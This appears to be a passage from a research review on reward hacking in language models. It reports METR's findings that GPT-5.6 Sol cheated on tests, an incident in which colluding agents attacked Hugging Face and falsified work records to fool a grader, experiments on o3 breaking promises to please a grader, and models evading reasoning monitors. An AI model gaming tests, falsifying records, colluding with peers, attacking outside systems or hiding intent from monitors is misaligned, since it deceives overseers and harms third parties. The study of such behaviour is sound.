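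Roger and colleagues scored a tampering detector by how often it rated a real positive above a fake one. Their techniques beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but didn't achieve the best possible performance. They wrote the tampering themselves instead of training a system to do it. In another dataset, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI with a profit target and also labeled whether the AI had really made the money, so the ground truth came from a model too.

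In June 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same tools. It counted a result as cheating if the model exploited a fault in the test environment or used a strategy the task forbade. In some runs, the model uncovered hidden tests or answers.

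| How METR counts the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust, though other test results and the general trend persuaded it that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals. Cheating is one difficulty, and the small number of long tasks is another. As The Decoder reported, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can greatly change an estimate in this range.

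METR's test gave the model no reward to hack, so this wasn't strictly reward hacking. The model may have earned reward for similar exploits during training, or its training may have rewarded only persistence, which the model extended to cheating. The time-horizon results don't show which. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

### The Hugging Face incident

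In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers seemed a lesser motive.

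Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the answer for any task. They spent most of their later effort making the cheat look legitimate. They believed the scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer reached in the wrong way. They tried to replace their tasks with easier ones, falsify the records and interfere with the grading. In Everitt and Hutter's terms, falsifying the records is input tampering, and interfering with the grading comes close to reward-function tampering.

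As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the scorer check that the agents anticipated, so the original cheat would have worked.

That mistake is useful evidence about the agents' motives. An agent that habitually submitted any answer it could get would have submitted this one, but these agents held back, seemingly because of what they believed about the scorer.

The agents also did not act as if each cared only about its own reward. Some ran experiments that could make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. They gave up less than it might seem, since the agents recruiting volunteers often looked for ones with little budget left. But METR found that agents joined the attack partly from a general inclination to help their peers, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

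*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. They seldom seemed interested in deceiving people. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records, all of them small tests that were easy to notice.

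The agents also left their written reasoning alone, even though it discussed the cheating and a scorer that could read all of their work would have found it. METR suggests that training may have taught them not to worry about their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on what its models write there. If so, they left it alone out of learned habit, though the rest of their plan was deliberate.

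All of this depends heavily on what the agents wrote about their own reasons, and METR had to rely on AI systems that were often unreliable to read most of it. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the message board, so they don't show how the many others behaved. METR's remit also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, which would be the most useful thing to know when choosing between the explanations.

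### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, test a model's motives without relying on its own account of them. They train two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents about what its graders and developers prefer. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then face the same choice. Each copy should choose what the leadership prefers if the model serves its developers, or what the grader rewards if it serves the grader.

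Simply stating the preferences in the prompt works less well, because models may identify the prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 identified the conflict between grader and user as a test and favoured the user.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

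| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader would reward, although it looked honest with the second set of documents.

The researchers also looked at harmless choices of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers rose on average during training, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over the same period, so the later versions had probably not just become more suggestible.

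This test is closer to Turner's than the evidence from cheating is. The 87% figure wouldn't satisfy him, because finishing the task and getting the grader's approval go together there. The 9% figure is more interesting because the model usually gave up finishing the task when it believed the grader preferred honesty. But the model had not tried to influence the grader, which Turner's test also requires.

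The method can't distinguish a model that seeks reward from one that seeks the grader's verdict, since both would act on the same beliefs. Højmark and colleagues deliberately use "reward-seeking" for either, and also for a model that pleases the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. So these results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model track its grader, but they don't show what the model would do with a grader it could control.

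### From small exploits to larger ones

Training a model to cheat seems to make it respond more strongly to what its grader supposedly prefers. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to exploit tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted that version's behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model.

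According to Williams and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), by Denison and colleagues, used a carefully designed series of training tasks to test whether a model would progress from small exploits such as flattery to tampering with the reward itself. The model did so only in very rare cases.

Højmark and colleagues cite *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models misbehave more in situations unlike those in training. If so, training on exploitable coding tests can make a model misbehave in tasks unrelated to coding. That doesn't mean the model has adopted reward as a goal, because it may have learned something more general about what kind of assistant it is or which rules it can ignore.

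### Evidence on remedies

Penalizing detected tampering works best when an agent has little reason to tamper. In the world with the movable blocks, Uesato and colleagues added their detector's penalty to an agent that could not raise its own reward by tampering, and the share of episodes with tampering fell from 6% to 2%. The same penalty failed for the agent that could raise its own reward.

Williams and colleagues had a similar problem with their chatbots. They mixed in examples from standard safety training, up to 75% of the data, but the chatbots remained nearly as harmful. The examples improved their scores on safety tests, which could mislead a developer into thinking the remedy had worked.

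Another language model then screened the conversations and removed harmful ones before the chatbot learned from them. This helped in several settings, although no version of the screening was clearly best. In the booking task, screening stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which was harder for the screening model to recognise as harmful.

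Teaching a model good values before training it on rewards that conflict with them does not always keep it from learning to cheat. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught the open model gpt-oss-20b a written constitution whose rules included being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then trained it on coding tasks in which cheating earned reward. Without the constitution, such training raised the model's rate of cheating on one set of impossible tasks from 3% to 38%. The models taught the constitution also learned to cheat, and continuing to reward them for following it didn't reduce the cheating.

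Like the safety-trained chatbot, these models bear on the claim that early values can resist later rewards. They are weaker evidence against it than they first appear. Before the coding training began, the models with a constitution cheated less than the original on short written tasks but about as often on one of the coding tests, so they may never have learned to apply the rule to code. After the training, they still cheated less on the written tasks, which suggests that some of the earlier teaching survived where the rewards hadn't directly opposed it.

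Giving the models reasons for the rules made little difference. In a companion experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as math problems. The models with a constitution kept the rules in some form but learned to reason around them. By the end of training, they argued in 92% of their harmful answers that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same training.

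In a different approach, inoculation prompting, designers tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that using it no longer conflicts with what they asked for. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly limits the wider misbehaviour but can still have unwanted effects. In a related study discussed by Khursheed and colleagues, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that training a model on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable didn't prevent wider misbehaviour once the model had learned to hack.

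Designers can try to detect cheating they can't prevent. Baker and colleagues (2025), cited by Khursheed and colleagues, found that a monitor catches far more cheating on coding tasks if it reads the model's reasoning as well as its actions. But training against such a monitor teaches models to hide their intentions. Khursheed and colleagues didn't train against their models' reasoning, yet monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models with a constitution than by the original model.

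In June, METR praised OpenAI for avoiding that kind of training and for closely monitoring its own use of the models. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct somewhat reassuring, because the model cheated openly and OpenAI had noticed and reported related incidents. It thought OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. Less than three weeks later, agents were attacking Hugging Face, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. OpenAI has since said that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May.

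METR had also warned that it might become more worried if later models showed much less misconduct, because the models might have learned to avoid detection instead of stopping cheating. An outside evaluator can't tell which happened without deep access to the company's internal systems.
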